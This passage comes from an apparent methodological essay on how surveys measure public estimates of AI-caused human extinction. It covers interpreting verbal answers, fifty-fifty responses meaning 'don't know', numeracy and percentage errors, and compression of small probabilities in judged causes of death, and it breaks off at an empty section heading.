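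General norms may well give the wrong number for an outcome as severe as extinction, but it isn't clear in which direction. Suppose a respondent would call a 30% chance of extinction "unlikely" because she uses the word for higher probabilities when the event is terrible. An analyst who converts her answer to 15% has halved her estimate. Another respondent might think the chance is 5%, and would call a 5% chance of rain "very unlikely", but feel that using those words for extinction would make light of it. She picks "somewhat likely" to be safe, and the analyst records about 50%. The experiments on readers make the first error plausible but don't rule out the second, because participants didn't choose words for their own beliefs. The experiments also didn't cover harms anywhere near as severe as extinction.

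Words can also raise people's estimates of small chances. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study in which Peter Knapp and colleagues tested how people understand the risks of a cancer treatment. Some participants saw only a number, such as "up to 1 in 10", and others saw the number with a word such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but those who saw the word overestimated them by far more.

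### Converting the Politico answers

An editor who wants to turn the Politico results into an average probability of extinction has to assign a probability to each answer, and could reasonably do so in either of two ways.

In the first, she treats the answers as points on a probability scale. She sets "almost certain" at 95% and "very small or no risk" at 2%, and spaces the other two evenly between them, which puts "significant" at 64% and "moderate" at 33%. In the second, she takes risk to mean chance combined with harm. "Almost certain" stays at 95% because it describes probability alone. But with everyone's life at stake, she counts a 10% chance as a significant risk, a 1% chance as a moderate one, and a chance of about 0.01% as "very small or no risk".

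| Answer | Share of respondents | Risk as chance | Risk as chance and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 95% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 64% | 10% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 33% | 1% |
| Very small or no risk | 22% | 2% | 0.01% |
| **Average** | | **45%** | **22%** |
| **Median** | | **33%** | **1%** |

To get the averages, she multiplies each share by its value, adds the results and divides by 85, because the four answers cover 85% of respondents. With the first set of values, the sum is 17 × 95 + 20 × 64 + 26 × 33 + 22 × 2 = 3,797, and dividing by 85 gives about 45%. The second set gives 22%. The other 15% of respondents presumably had no opinion. If she counted them as zeros, the averages would be 38% and 18%.

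The average therefore falls by half, even though no respondent changed an answer. Sampling error has a much smaller effect. The poll's margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, and moving 2.2% of the sample from the top answer to the bottom one would lower the first average by only about 2.4 points.

The average would have fallen further without the 17% of people at the top, who account for nearly nine-tenths of the 22%. Excluding them, the two averages are 32% and 3%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether they meant that AI almost certainly *will* destroy humanity or that it almost certainly *could*. If they meant *could*, and would put the chance of it happening at 20%, the average on the second set of values drops from 22% to 7%.

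The median moves much more, from 33% to 1%, because the middle answer is "moderate risk" and the median is whatever number the editor has assigned to that phrase. With 33%, she could report that the typical American sees a one-in-three chance of AI destroying humanity. With 1%, she could report that the typical American is less worried than the domain experts in the XPT.

Neither value for "moderate risk" is a mistake. Someone who agrees with those experts that the chance is 3% would have to choose "very small or no risk" under the first set of values, but would fall between "moderate" and "significant" under the second. Respondents won't all use the same set, so two people with the same belief can give different answers, and the probabilities that two people mean by "moderate" can differ by a factor of 33 or more. Adding or removing a "small risk" option just below "moderate" would also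 lead some people to switch between the two without changing their minds about AI.

Surveying more people wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about what the phrase means, not how many people chose it. The editor could learn more by asking some of the people who said "moderate" to give a percentage too, although their answers would have all the problems of a percentage scale. Otherwise, she can report that 63% of Americans chose "moderate" or stronger, and repeat the question in the same words next year. A large change in that share would probably mean that opinion had moved, although the probabilities people had in mind before and after would still be unknown.

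## Recognising fifty-fifty answers that mean "don't know"

If an editor went back to the people who said "moderate" and asked them for a percentage, many would probably say 50%. Some would mean that extinction is as likely as not. Others would say 50% because they have no idea, and these are fifty-fifty answers.

On most survey topics, taking a 50% that means "don't know" literally causes a limited error. If someone says there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow but would have said 30% after checking the sky, their answer is off by 20 percentage points. For extinction caused by AI, 50% is more than 130 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a few such answers can account for most of an average.

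### Where the extra 50s come from

In earlier surveys, people's estimates of the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had a bump at 50 that seemed out of place. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) showed that the bump appears when people have to come up with a percentage themselves and vanishes when they choose from a scale that shows the possible answers.

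Their explanation is that a person with no number in mind responds to an open question by thinking "well, it's fifty-fifty", then writes 50 because that is the closest match in a percentage box. Interviews support this: when people thought aloud while answering open questions, they often said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty rather than to give a number. A printed scale makes people think about where their answer belongs on it, so the phrase is less likely to determine what they choose.

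Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, found 50s especially common among people with low numeracy. Whether the question is about a group or an individual probably matters too. A respondent asked how many of 100 smokers will get lung cancer has something to count, but one asked about a particular smoker may reason that he either will or won't get it, and say fifty-fifty. Questions about extinction can only be of the second kind, because there is one humanity. Most respondents also have no control over the outcome, which might otherwise give them a view of their own about it. Extinction questions therefore probably attract more fifty-fifty answers than most health questions do, though this is a guess based on the mechanism.

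The answer format had a large effect in Bruine de Bruin and Carman's Dutch experiment. Across its eighteen questions, 13% of the answers in the open box were exactly 50%, 13% were 0%, and 5% were 100%. On the plain visual line, these shares fell to 3%, 1% and 1%.

That overstates the improvement. The computer stored answers to two decimal places, so it might record 49.63 for someone aiming at 50. When Bruine de Bruin and Carman rounded all answers to whole numbers, 50% made up 9% of answers on the plain line and 8% on the magnifier scale. By this count the visual scales removed about a third of the 50s, and maybe fewer, because someone aiming at 50 with a mouse can also land on 48. The bump shrank but was still there, whereas in 1999 it had disappeared.

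The experimenters also gave respondents an 11-question numeracy test and compared people who scored below the median with the rest. The table gives the share of answers at each value, after rounding to whole numbers.

| Response format | Numeracy | 50% | 0% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open box | Low | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Open box | High | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| Visual line | Low | 10% | 4% | 2% |
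| Visual line | High | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Line with magnifier | Low | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Line with magnifier | High | 6% | 9% | 4% |

Less numerate people gave 1.5 times as many 50s as the others in the open box, a gap of five percentage points that narrowed to two or three with the visual scales. But numerate people also gave plenty of 50s, so a sample of graduates such as the XPT's would still include some.

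Answers on the scales were more closely related to facts about the respondents than answers typed in the open box. The correlation between people's age and their judged chance of dying within ten years was 0.43 in the open box and 0.49 on the plain line, where 0 would mean no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the judged chance of catching flu without a flu shot and actually getting the shot in the next four months rose from 0.27 to 0.38. This counts against the possibility that the scales merely scatter the fifty-fifty answers, so that a person with no idea clicks on 38 or 61 instead of typing 50, because scatter should weaken the correlations. The evidence is not decisive, since only a small part of the answers had moved away from 50 and random scatter among so few would not have weakened the correlations much.

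The formats that produced fewer 50s also didn't produce lower averages. One question asked for the chance of catching flu and dying of it despite a flu shot, which for most people is far below 1%. The mean answer was 9.7% in the open box, 11.9% on the plain line and 11.4% with the magnifier. Replacing the open box with a line in a survey about extinction might give a smoother distribution but much the same mean.

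### Asking people what they meant

A more direct approach is to ask people whether they meant their answer as an estimate. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chance of living or dying over the next ten years, and then to say whether their number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People who had answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know than people who had given other numbers. Less educated and less numerate respondents used 50% more often, apparently because they more often didn't know.

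The explanations also predicted the quality of the numbers. When people said they did not know the chances, their answers were less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists. This suggests that the follow-up question picks out poorer estimates, and not just people who are modest about good ones.

In the later Dutch experiment, half the respondents got a version of this follow-up with four replies. They could call their number a relatively good estimate that they either weren't quite sure of or didn't like to think about too much. Otherwise they could choose "I actually have no idea about the chances" or "No one can know the chances".

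Less numerate people chose the last reply for 64% of the answers they explained, on average, and more numerate people for 51%. These shares cover answers of every size, not only 50%. Discarding every answer explained this way would remove more than half of the data, even though the answers as a whole were clearly related to people's age and health.

"No one can know" is an even weaker reason for discarding an answer about extinction. Nobody can know the chance of extinction in the way an insurer knows the chance of a house fire, so a superforecaster who had settled on 0.38% after months of work could truthfully tick that box. A respondent who ticks "no idea" is saying that their number isn't a real estimate. An extinction survey that used this follow-up would do well to record the two replies separately and set aside only the answers that came with "no idea".

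It should also put the question to everyone. In the Dutch data, people who said that no one can know were two or three percentage points more likely than others to have answered 50%, but they were also more likely to have answered 0%. In 2023, 13% of US adults put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and some of them may have been declining to guess. The mean is less sensitive to this, since a zero from somebody who would otherwise have said 1% is only one point too low.

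### Evidence that some 50s are real answers

Economists have worried about the same bump because they use survey probabilities to study saving and investment. Much of their evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50. In 2008, respondents estimated the chance that shares in a mutual fund would gain value over the coming year. Those who said 50% were then asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were unsure about the chances. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, reports that 62% of them were unsure (2,124 of 3,399). The others may have meant 50% literally.

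Gouret looked for uninformative answers without asking people about them. He used a telephone survey from 1999 to 2001 in which Americans imagined putting $1,000 into a mutual fund and named the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth in a year. Suppose someone said $600 and $1,100. The interviewer then asked for the chance that the investment would be worth more than $500. Since she had just said it wouldn't fall below $600, she should have answered close to 100%. If she said 50% instead, her answer was inconsistent with her range, and Gouret counted it as uninformative.

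By this test, at least 55% to 70% of the 50s were uninformative, depending on the survey wave. Some of the remaining 50s may be uninformative too, because the test works only when the amount in the question lies outside the range the person gave. Between 35% and 40% of the answers that failed were numbers other than 50, mostly round ones, so a survey that asks follow-up questions only of people who say 50% will miss a good deal of guessing.

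A similar check is possible for the XPT graduates, who gave both a probability of extinction by 2100 and a year for extinction. Anyone who gave a probability of 50% and the year 2500 would have contradicted themselves.

Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, give the best case for keeping answers of 50%. They built a statistical model of how people answer probability questions, using data from Health and Retirement Study participants who were asked the same questions up to seven times over 12 years. In the model, a person first decides whether to refuse, to say 50% to mean "don't know", or to report a probability. If she reports a probability, she may round it to the nearest multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percentage points.

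The model can tell rounding from not knowing because people who round to the nearest 50 produce 0s and 100s as well as 50s. On three questions (about receiving an inheritance, leaving one, and working full-time past the age of 62), there were enough 0s and 100s for rounding to account for almost all of the 50s. On the fourth, about developing a health problem that limits work, there were far too many 50s for rounding to explain. *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, a later version of the study with six questions, concludes that 50s meaning "don't know" matter for some of the probabilities.

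The questions differ, which would explain why this seems to conflict with Gouret's result. People know something about their parents' money and their own retirement plans, while many have little idea what the stock market will do. Extinction is surely more like the stock market. Rounding can't turn a very low estimate into 50% either. A person who rounds to the nearest 50 reports 50% when she believes something between 25% and 75%, and would report 0% if she believed 2%. So a sincere 50% about extinction, however coarsely rounded, has to come from someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility.

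A person's other answers can help show how coarsely she rounds. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that about half of the respondents in the Health and Retirement Study rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. They propose replacing each answer with a range whose width depends on how the person answered other questions on similar subjects. Someone who says 3%, 40% and 85% elsewhere would get a narrower range around her 50% than someone who only answers 0, 50 or 100. The method needs many questions per person. The Health and Retirement Study asks more than 20 in each wave, but a poll with one question about AI doesn't provide the other answers needed to estimate how a person rounds.

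### Keeping, dropping and redistributing 50s

Suppose that 100 people estimate the probability of extinction, and 43 say 1%, 31 say 10%, 16 say 50% and 10 say 80%. Suppose also that 10 of the 16 who said 50% would admit, if asked, that they had no idea. An analyst can treat the 50% answers in several ways, each of which relies on a different assumption.

| Treatment | Assumption | Mean | Median |
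|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 16 | Everyone who says 50% means it | 19.5% | 10% |
| Drop all 16 | Nobody means it, and these people would otherwise have answered like the rest | 13.7% | 1% |
| Ask again and drop the 10 | People can say what they meant, and the 10 would otherwise have answered like the rest | 16.1% | 10% |
| Spread the 10 evenly from 0% to 100% | People with no idea would have used the whole scale | 19.5% | 10% |
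| Allow the 10 any value from 0% to 100% | None about what the 10 believe | 14.5–24.5% | 1–10% |

People with less education and lower numeracy give more answers of 50%, so dropping every 50 leaves fewer of these people in the sample. A survey weighted to represent all adults would no longer do so, and the analyst would have to weight it again. Even then, she would be assuming that the less numerate people who gave a different number can represent those who said 50%.

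Spreading the answers out simplifies a method from *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) for correcting data already collected with open questions. The paper offers two procedures, both of which estimate how many 50s a numerical scale would have produced and redistribute the excess. The researchers tried them on some of their own earlier data, then applied them to the judgements of specialists in groundwater pollution, so the problem is not confined to lay people.

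Their comparisons of the two formats suggested that people who answer fifty-fifty in an open box would pick numbers anywhere from 0 to 100 on a printed scale. If so, redistributing their answers across the scale makes the graph look more natural but doesn't make the mean any more believable. The ten people in the example still average 50% and still don't know the probability. Most of the other answers about extinction lie near the bottom of the scale, so it would be odd to let ten guesses spread across the whole scale contribute a quarter of the mean.

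Reporting the last row is the most honest choice when nobody has asked a follow-up question that could narrow the range, but the data then establish little. The median could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, a range that includes the estimates of both the XPT graduates and the domain experts.

The medians in the table are either 1% or 10% because the answers cluster at a few values. In general, when 16% of a sample say 50% and the median is lower than that, dropping them leaves 84% of the answers. Half of 84 is 42, so the new median is the answer that was at the 42nd percentile. In a large sample with smoothly spread answers, that is usually close to the old median. In the example, the answers jump from 1% to 10% between the 42nd and 50th percentiles, so the median falls from 10% to 1%.

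Fifty-fifty answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. If 90% of respondents say 0.1% and the other 10% say 50%, the median is 0.1%, but the mean is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5.1%, which is 51 times what most respondents said. A newspaper could report that the public sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction when nobody in the sample gave an answer near that. So fifty-fifty answers can easily explain a high mean, but they can't explain a high median unless there are a great many of them.

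### Fifty-fifty answers in surveys about AI

The 2023 survey of US adults, which had a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, shows how much fifty-fifty answers that mean "don't know" could raise the mean. Suppose that 16% of the sample said 50%, slightly more than the 13% of answers in the Dutch open box but less than the 22% of people who said 50% about the stock market in the Health and Retirement Study in 2008. Dropping all of these answers would lower the mean from 26% to about 21%. Lowering it to 5% would require 47% of the sample to have said 50%, which would be nearly everyone above the median.

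The median would move to the old 42nd percentile. It could fall to the superforecasters' 0.38% only if 42% of Americans had answered 0.38% or less. Although 13% said zero, the most common answer was around 1%. Fifty-fifty answers may well have inflated this survey's results, but something else must explain most of the gap with the superforecasters. If pollsters published the share of answers at exactly 50%, readers could calculate this effect instead of guessing.

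In the 2026 LEAP survey, the public's median estimate was 35%, half the superforecasters' 70%. Fifty-fifty answers that meant "don't know" could have made this gap look smaller than it was. Any such answers from the public were above the public's median, so removing them would either lower that median and widen the gap or leave both unchanged.

Some samples do have a median of about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spoke with the physicist Greg Kestin. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%.

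The question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity as well as extinction. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a much higher answer to this question than to one without that condition.

The respondents were also unusual because they had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about a book with that title. About half of the roughly 180 people who came are missing from the matched results. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people in those results agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls that used the same statement, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Opinion may have moved since then, but the most natural explanation is that worried people are more likely to attend.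 Weighting by age or education would not make this audience representative of the public, because its members differ from the public in their interest in what the survey was measuring.

The answer options create a different problem. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, each with a verbal label, instead of typing a number. The middle range, 40% to 60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which means nearly the same as "fifty-fifty", so it was an obvious choice for anyone who had no idea of the probability.

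The median didn't necessarily come from such people. Of the 89 respondents, 51 (57%) chose 40% or higher and 38 chose less. The median is the 45th answer from the bottom, so it would fall in the coin-flip range if as few as seven people had chosen that range. Dropping everyone in that range could even raise the median. The median of the remaining answers would be above 60% if fewer than 13 people had been dropped, and below 40% if more than 13 had.

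The respondents' reported familiarity with the topic also counts against ignorance as the main explanation. Only 16 had heard little or nothing about the arguments before, and people who knew the topic well gave similar answers before the talk to people who did not. However, someone can know the arguments and still not know what probability to give, and only 17% were very or completely confident in their answers. The lowest option on the confidence question was "pure guess", so an analyst with the individual responses could check whether the people who chose it tended to answer 50%.

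The ranges also make the averages look more exact than they are. To calculate the mean, Kestin and Soares counted every answer as the midpoint of its range, so 41% and 59% both counted as 50%. The reported median of 50% is also a midpoint, and the true median could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. After the talk, the median moved up one range, so the reported figure rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by only about 6 points. Everyone who chose "under 5%" was counted as answering 2.5%. A respondent who agreed with the superforecasters' 0.38% would have been counted at more than six times that figure, and one who believed the probability was 1 in 30 million would have been counted at 750,000 times their own estimate.

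## How numeracy affects estimates of rare catastrophes

Less numerate people give more answers of 50%, and their other answers may also misstate what they believe. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages, frequencies and probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will cause human extinction has to know that this equals 0.1% to enter it correctly in a percentage box. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a review for designers of medical decision aids, reports that about three-quarters of the US public can't make this conversion.

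### How researchers measure numeracy

One of the most widely used numeracy tests has 11 questions and comes from Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (*General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples*, 2001). They gave it to 463 adults aged 40 and over. Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues (*Health numeracy in Japan*, 2012) gave a translation to 300 adults who roughly matched the Japanese population in age, sex and education. The table shows six of the questions, slightly shortened, with the share of each sample that answered correctly.

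| Question | Answer | US sample | Japanese sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is the biggest risk: 1%, 10% or 5%? | 10% | 84% | 97% |
| Which is the biggest risk: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10? | 1 in 10 | 78% | 95% |
| A chance of 20 out of 100 is the same as what percentage? | 20% | 70% | 93% |
| The chance of winning a prize is 1%. How many of 1,000 ticket buyers win? | 10 | 60% | 82% |
| The chance of infection is .0005. How many of 10,000 people catch it? | 5 | 49% | 69% |
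| The chance of winning a car is 1 in 1,000. What percentage of tickets win? | 0.1% | 21% | 73% |

The US sample did far worse on the last question than on any of the others, and that question is the closest to what people have to do in an extinction survey. The Japanese respondents did much better, but more than a quarter still got it wrong.

The test is too easy to distinguish among people who are fairly good with numbers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman used it to divide their sample in the Dutch experiment with the visual scales. The median score was 9 out of 11, so their "low numeracy" group included people who had answered eight questions correctly. In *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012), 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, took the same test. They averaged 9.7, and nobody scored below 5.

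Cokely and colleagues designed the harder Berlin Numeracy Test for such people. One of its four questions describes a town of 1,000 people. Of the 500 who sing in a choir, 100 are men, and of the 500 who don't, 300 are men. What is the probability that a randomly chosen man is in the choir? The answer is 25%, because 100 of the 400 men sing. About half of the Berlin sample got this right. But none of the four questions includes a chance below 5%, so someone could get full marks and still not know how to write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. *The Numeric Understanding Measures (NUM)* presents a newer set of questions, in one of which respondents have to convert a smaller chance, 2 in 4,000, to 0.05%.

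Some researchers ask people to rate their own numeracy instead of testing it. *Measuring Numeracy without a Math Test* introduced the Subjective Numeracy Scale, in which four questions ask how good people think they are at various calculations and four ask how they like to receive numerical information. Among 703 members of the public at two hospitals, the ratings correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with scores on the 11-question test. People found the ratings quicker and less stressful than a test, which matters in a survey that respondents can abandon at any time. But that correlation leaves more than half of the variation in test scores unexplained. Many people who feel comfortable with percentages have also probably never had to write one below 1%.

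### How low numeracy can raise an answer

A respondent who avoids decimals but doesn't want to rule extinction out will type 1. Her 1% could mean 0.5%, or it could mean 1 in 30 million, which is 300,000 times lower than 1%. The most common answer in the 2023 survey of US adults was around 1%. We'd expect that if many people treated 1% as the smallest possible answer, though some who gave it may have meant it literally.

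This error can be very large as a ratio, but it is always less than one percentage point. If everyone in the 2023 survey who believed the chance was below 1% had typed 1, that would account for less than one point of the 26% mean. It can't explain the median of 15% either, because people who wanted the smallest available number would have typed 1. The XPT graduates' median was also above 1%.

Confusing decimals with percentages can cause larger errors. A probability of 10% is 0.1 as a decimal, so a person who half remembers this may treat 0.1% and 10% as the same. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 0.1% may then report 10%, which is 100 times too high. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A respondent who believes the chance is 10% may type 0.1 into a percentage box, and the analyst will record a probability 100 times too low.

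These mistakes don't cancel out in an average. Suppose that 100 people all believe the probability is 0.1%. Eighty report it correctly, ten report a number 100 times too high (10%), and ten report a number 100 times too low (0.001%). The median is still 0.1%, but the mean is about 1.1%, nearly eleven times what everybody believes. Each high answer is 9.9 percentage points too high, while a low answer can't be more than 0.1 points too low.

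People can also pay attention to a numerator and neglect its denominator, an error psychologists call denominator neglect. It is more common among less numerate people. Suppose 80 of 800 untreated patients die, compared with 5 of 100 treated patients. The treatment halves the risk, from 10% to 5%, but a reader who compares only the deaths, 80 and 5, will think it prevents nearly all of them. Denominator neglect could affect extinction estimates if a respondent thinks of five ways AI might kill everyone and bases her answer on those, without considering how many possible futures include none of them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the same neglect could lower her answer if she thought of five reasons for hope.

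People can also mistake a percentage reduction in a risk for a percentage of everyone exposed to it. In interviews with more than 10,000 Europeans, 27% of the British women said that screening 1,000 women for breast cancer would save 200 of them from dying of the disease. Trials suggest that it saves about one, because deaths fall from roughly 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. This is a 20% reduction, and a woman who had read "20%" could easily have taken it to mean 200 women in every 1,000.

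### Numeracy and estimates of real risks

The review for designers of decision aids links lower numeracy to overestimated risks. Some of the research behind this idea is about breast cancer. In 1997, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 500 female veterans in New England. The women read how much mammography reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer, then estimated their own risk with and without it. They also answered three numeracy questions. Among those who got all three wrong, about 6% adjusted their estimate by roughly the right amount, compared with 40% of those who got all three right. This difference shows how well the women could apply a percentage, not whether their first estimates were too high.

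A 2009 study of terrorism by Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters is closer to the question about extinction. People read invented forecasts of an attack, and less numerate readers generally thought the attack more likely. But the forecasts included a probability, whereas respondents in an extinction survey have to come up with their own.

Low numeracy also makes people more sensitive to how a risk is presented. UBC Sauder's *Numeracy* summarises a 2006 experiment by Peters and colleagues in which describing a risk as a percentage rather than a frequency made more difference to less numerate people. The experiment had fewer than 50 participants, and the reported test statistic implies that the difference in sensitivity between the groups explained only about 9% of the remaining variation in their answers.

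Okamoto and colleagues found something similar when they described the risk of an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. People with high numeracy scores rated the operation as equally risky either way. Those with low scores rated it about a quarter of a standard deviation riskier when they read the survival rate. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, as Schneider and colleagues report that people are more willing to accept a treatment described by its survival rate. So low numeracy may make answers more sensitive to how a risk is described without always raising them.

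The subject of the question may also matter, since extinction surely arouses strong feelings in some respondents. *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of how students judged scenarios about breast cancer and high blood pressure, cites earlier research which found that less numerate people are worse at combining how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, particularly when the outcome arouses strong feelings.

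No published survey about extinction or AI risk appears to have tested respondents' numeracy and compared their scores with their estimates. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and collected demographic information. A numeracy test would have been of little use there because listing causes requires no arithmetic, but surveys that ask for a percentage have more reason to include one.

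### Why graduates don't settle the matter

The XPT's public respondents were all college graduates, yet their median for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of 600,000 in the follow-up survey. Poor numeracy could still be the problem, since the US sample in which only 21% could convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage was also highly educated. In a group of 85 physicians at an American medical centre, a quarter got the same conversion wrong. More than half of the XPT graduates may have had trouble writing very small percentages, which would be enough to move the median.

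Trouble with percentages still doesn't explain why the second median was as low as 1 in 30 million. A graduate who believed the chance was 1 in 1,000, but typed 2% because he couldn't convert it, should have answered "1 in 1,000" in the follow-up. Bad arithmetic could account for the whole fall only if most of the graduates had believed from the start that the chance was something like 1 in 30 million, yet had typed a percentage above 1 rather than 0 or 1. Some may have done so, but it is hard to believe that the typical graduate did.

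If a future survey finds that less numerate people give higher estimates of the probability of extinction, poor arithmetic won't be the only possible explanation. Rolison, Morsanyi and Peters (2020), in *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, found that better educated people were more numerate, less anxious about mathematics and better at understanding health risks. More numerate people also tend to trust numerical information more. They may therefore have read more about AI, or be more willing to believe a forecaster who says the risk is small. Someone with excellent arithmetic could still give a high estimate because she has no interest in AI and a low opinion of experts.

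Studies of disease have a further problem, because people's own risks differ. The review *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* notes that people with low numeracy have been in hospital more often. If they also give higher estimates of their chance of falling ill, they may be partly right. This problem doesn't arise with human extinction, because the risk is the same for everybody.

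Researchers can try to remove such influences statistically. Cokely and colleagues asked their Berlin participants to interpret claims about everyday risks, such as weather forecasts and the benefits of cancer screening. The quarter with the lowest scores on the four-question test got 66% of these right, and the highest-scoring quarter got 84%. A person one standard deviation above average in numeracy did about 0.34 standard deviations better than average at interpreting the claims. Allowing for intelligence reduced this only to 0.31. Allowing instead for scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three mathematical problems that measure how impulsively people answer, reduced it to 0.23. So numeracy seems to involve more than general intelligence. But people could find the correct answers about everyday risks by reading carefully, and nobody can work out the probability of extinction that way.

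Carelessness could also produce a correlation between numeracy and extinction estimates. Someone who rushes through an online survey will do badly on a numeracy test and may also enter a random number for the probability of extinction. In the Berlin sample, numeracy had almost no correlation with persistence or conscientiousness, which is mildly reassuring. However, those participants did about six hours of testing for €40, mostly in a laboratory, while an online respondent may spend only a few minutes on a survey and face no consequences for rushing.

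### What training and visual aids can do

If poor numeracy raises people's estimates of rare catastrophes, teaching them to work with numbers should lower those estimates. In two randomised trials published in 2007, Woloshin, Schwartz and H. Gilbert Welch gave some people a short booklet on understanding medical risks and others a general health booklet. In the trial with people of high socioeconomic status, 74% of those who got the risk booklet passed a test on interpreting medical data, compared with 56% of the others. In the trial with people of lower status, the figures were 44% and 26%. A booklet can therefore help people interpret risks, but someone who passes such a test won't necessarily give a better estimate of an unprecedented event.

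Icon arrays can also help. These are grids of small figures in which a different colour marks the people affected, so the viewer sees the numerator and the denominator together. *Communicating Treatment Risk Reduction to People With Low Numeracy Skills* (Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, 2009) compared descriptions of treatments with and without icon arrays in national samples from the United States and Germany. When the treated and untreated groups differed in size, readers tended to neglect the denominator, especially if they were less numerate. Icon arrays removed the problem. In a separate US study, García-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer found that visual aids were most useful to people who had low numeracy but were good at reading graphs, so pictures won't help everyone who struggles with percentages.

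Researchers use these arrays to communicate a probability they already know, while an extinction survey has to get one from the respondent. She could answer by colouring in figures, but in a grid of 1,000 the smallest chance above zero is 0.1%, and she might treat one figure as the smallest possible answer, just as others treat 1%. Showing 1 in 30 million would take 30 million figures, which would cover 30 square metres even if each took up only one square millimetre.

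A visual line with a magnified lower end takes up much less room, and less numerate people don't seem to mind visual scales. In the Dutch experiment, both more and less numerate respondents rated the survey highest when they answered on a plain line, although their average estimates didn't fall.

An experiment could test more directly whether arithmetic errors inflate the estimates. All respondents would take a numeracy test, and a random half would then practise turning chances into percentages before anyone answered the question about extinction. The practice questions should cover a harmless topic, such as raffle tickets, and include both large and tiny chances so that they don't suggest an answer. If arithmetic errors are the cause, the people who practised should give lower estimates, especially those with low test scores. If people who practised still say 15% after learning that this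 is about 1 in 7, their high estimates have some other cause.

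## Why small probabilities are reported as larger ones

People tend to overestimate very small quantities and underestimate very large ones, so their answers are closer together than the true values. This tendency, called compression, could raise lay estimates of extinction even among respondents who are good at arithmetic and aren't especially frightened. Practice with percentages won't correct a mistaken sense of how often things happen.

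### Estimates of causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death. In one experiment, people recruited through a student newspaper advertisement estimated how many Americans die of each cause every year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. The table shows the geometric mean of the estimates for some of the causes. A few huge answers affect a geometric mean less than they affect an ordinary mean.

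| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by group told 50,000 | Estimate by group told 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Whooping cough | 15 | 171 | 51 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group estimated only 68 times as many and the second group 244 times. On average, the first group overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the rest. For the second group, the threshold was about 250 deaths a year.

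The figure of 50,000 seems to have acted as an anchor, since the group that saw it gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The effect was largest for rare causes. That group's estimate for botulism was more than four times the other group's, while its estimate for heart disease was only a fifth higher. If the same is true of extinction, the examples in a survey will most affect the answers of people who think the risk is tiny.

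In another experiment, students and members of the League of Women Voters said which of two causes was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and how many times more likely. Their answer sheet had a scale running from 1 to 1,000,000 in powers of ten, and the instructions said that one cause might be a million times as likely as the other. The students compressed the ratios even though the scale had plenty of room for extreme answers. For example, stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average answer was 106.

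People don't seem to underestimate large ratios because they are reluctant to write big numbers. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to use the same kind of ratio to compare how common different English words are, people did not underestimate the large ratios. For occupations, they did so only at about 1,000 to 1. People see words all the time but have much less experience of deaths, which suggests that they underestimate large ratios more when they know less about the subject.

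### Memorable cases

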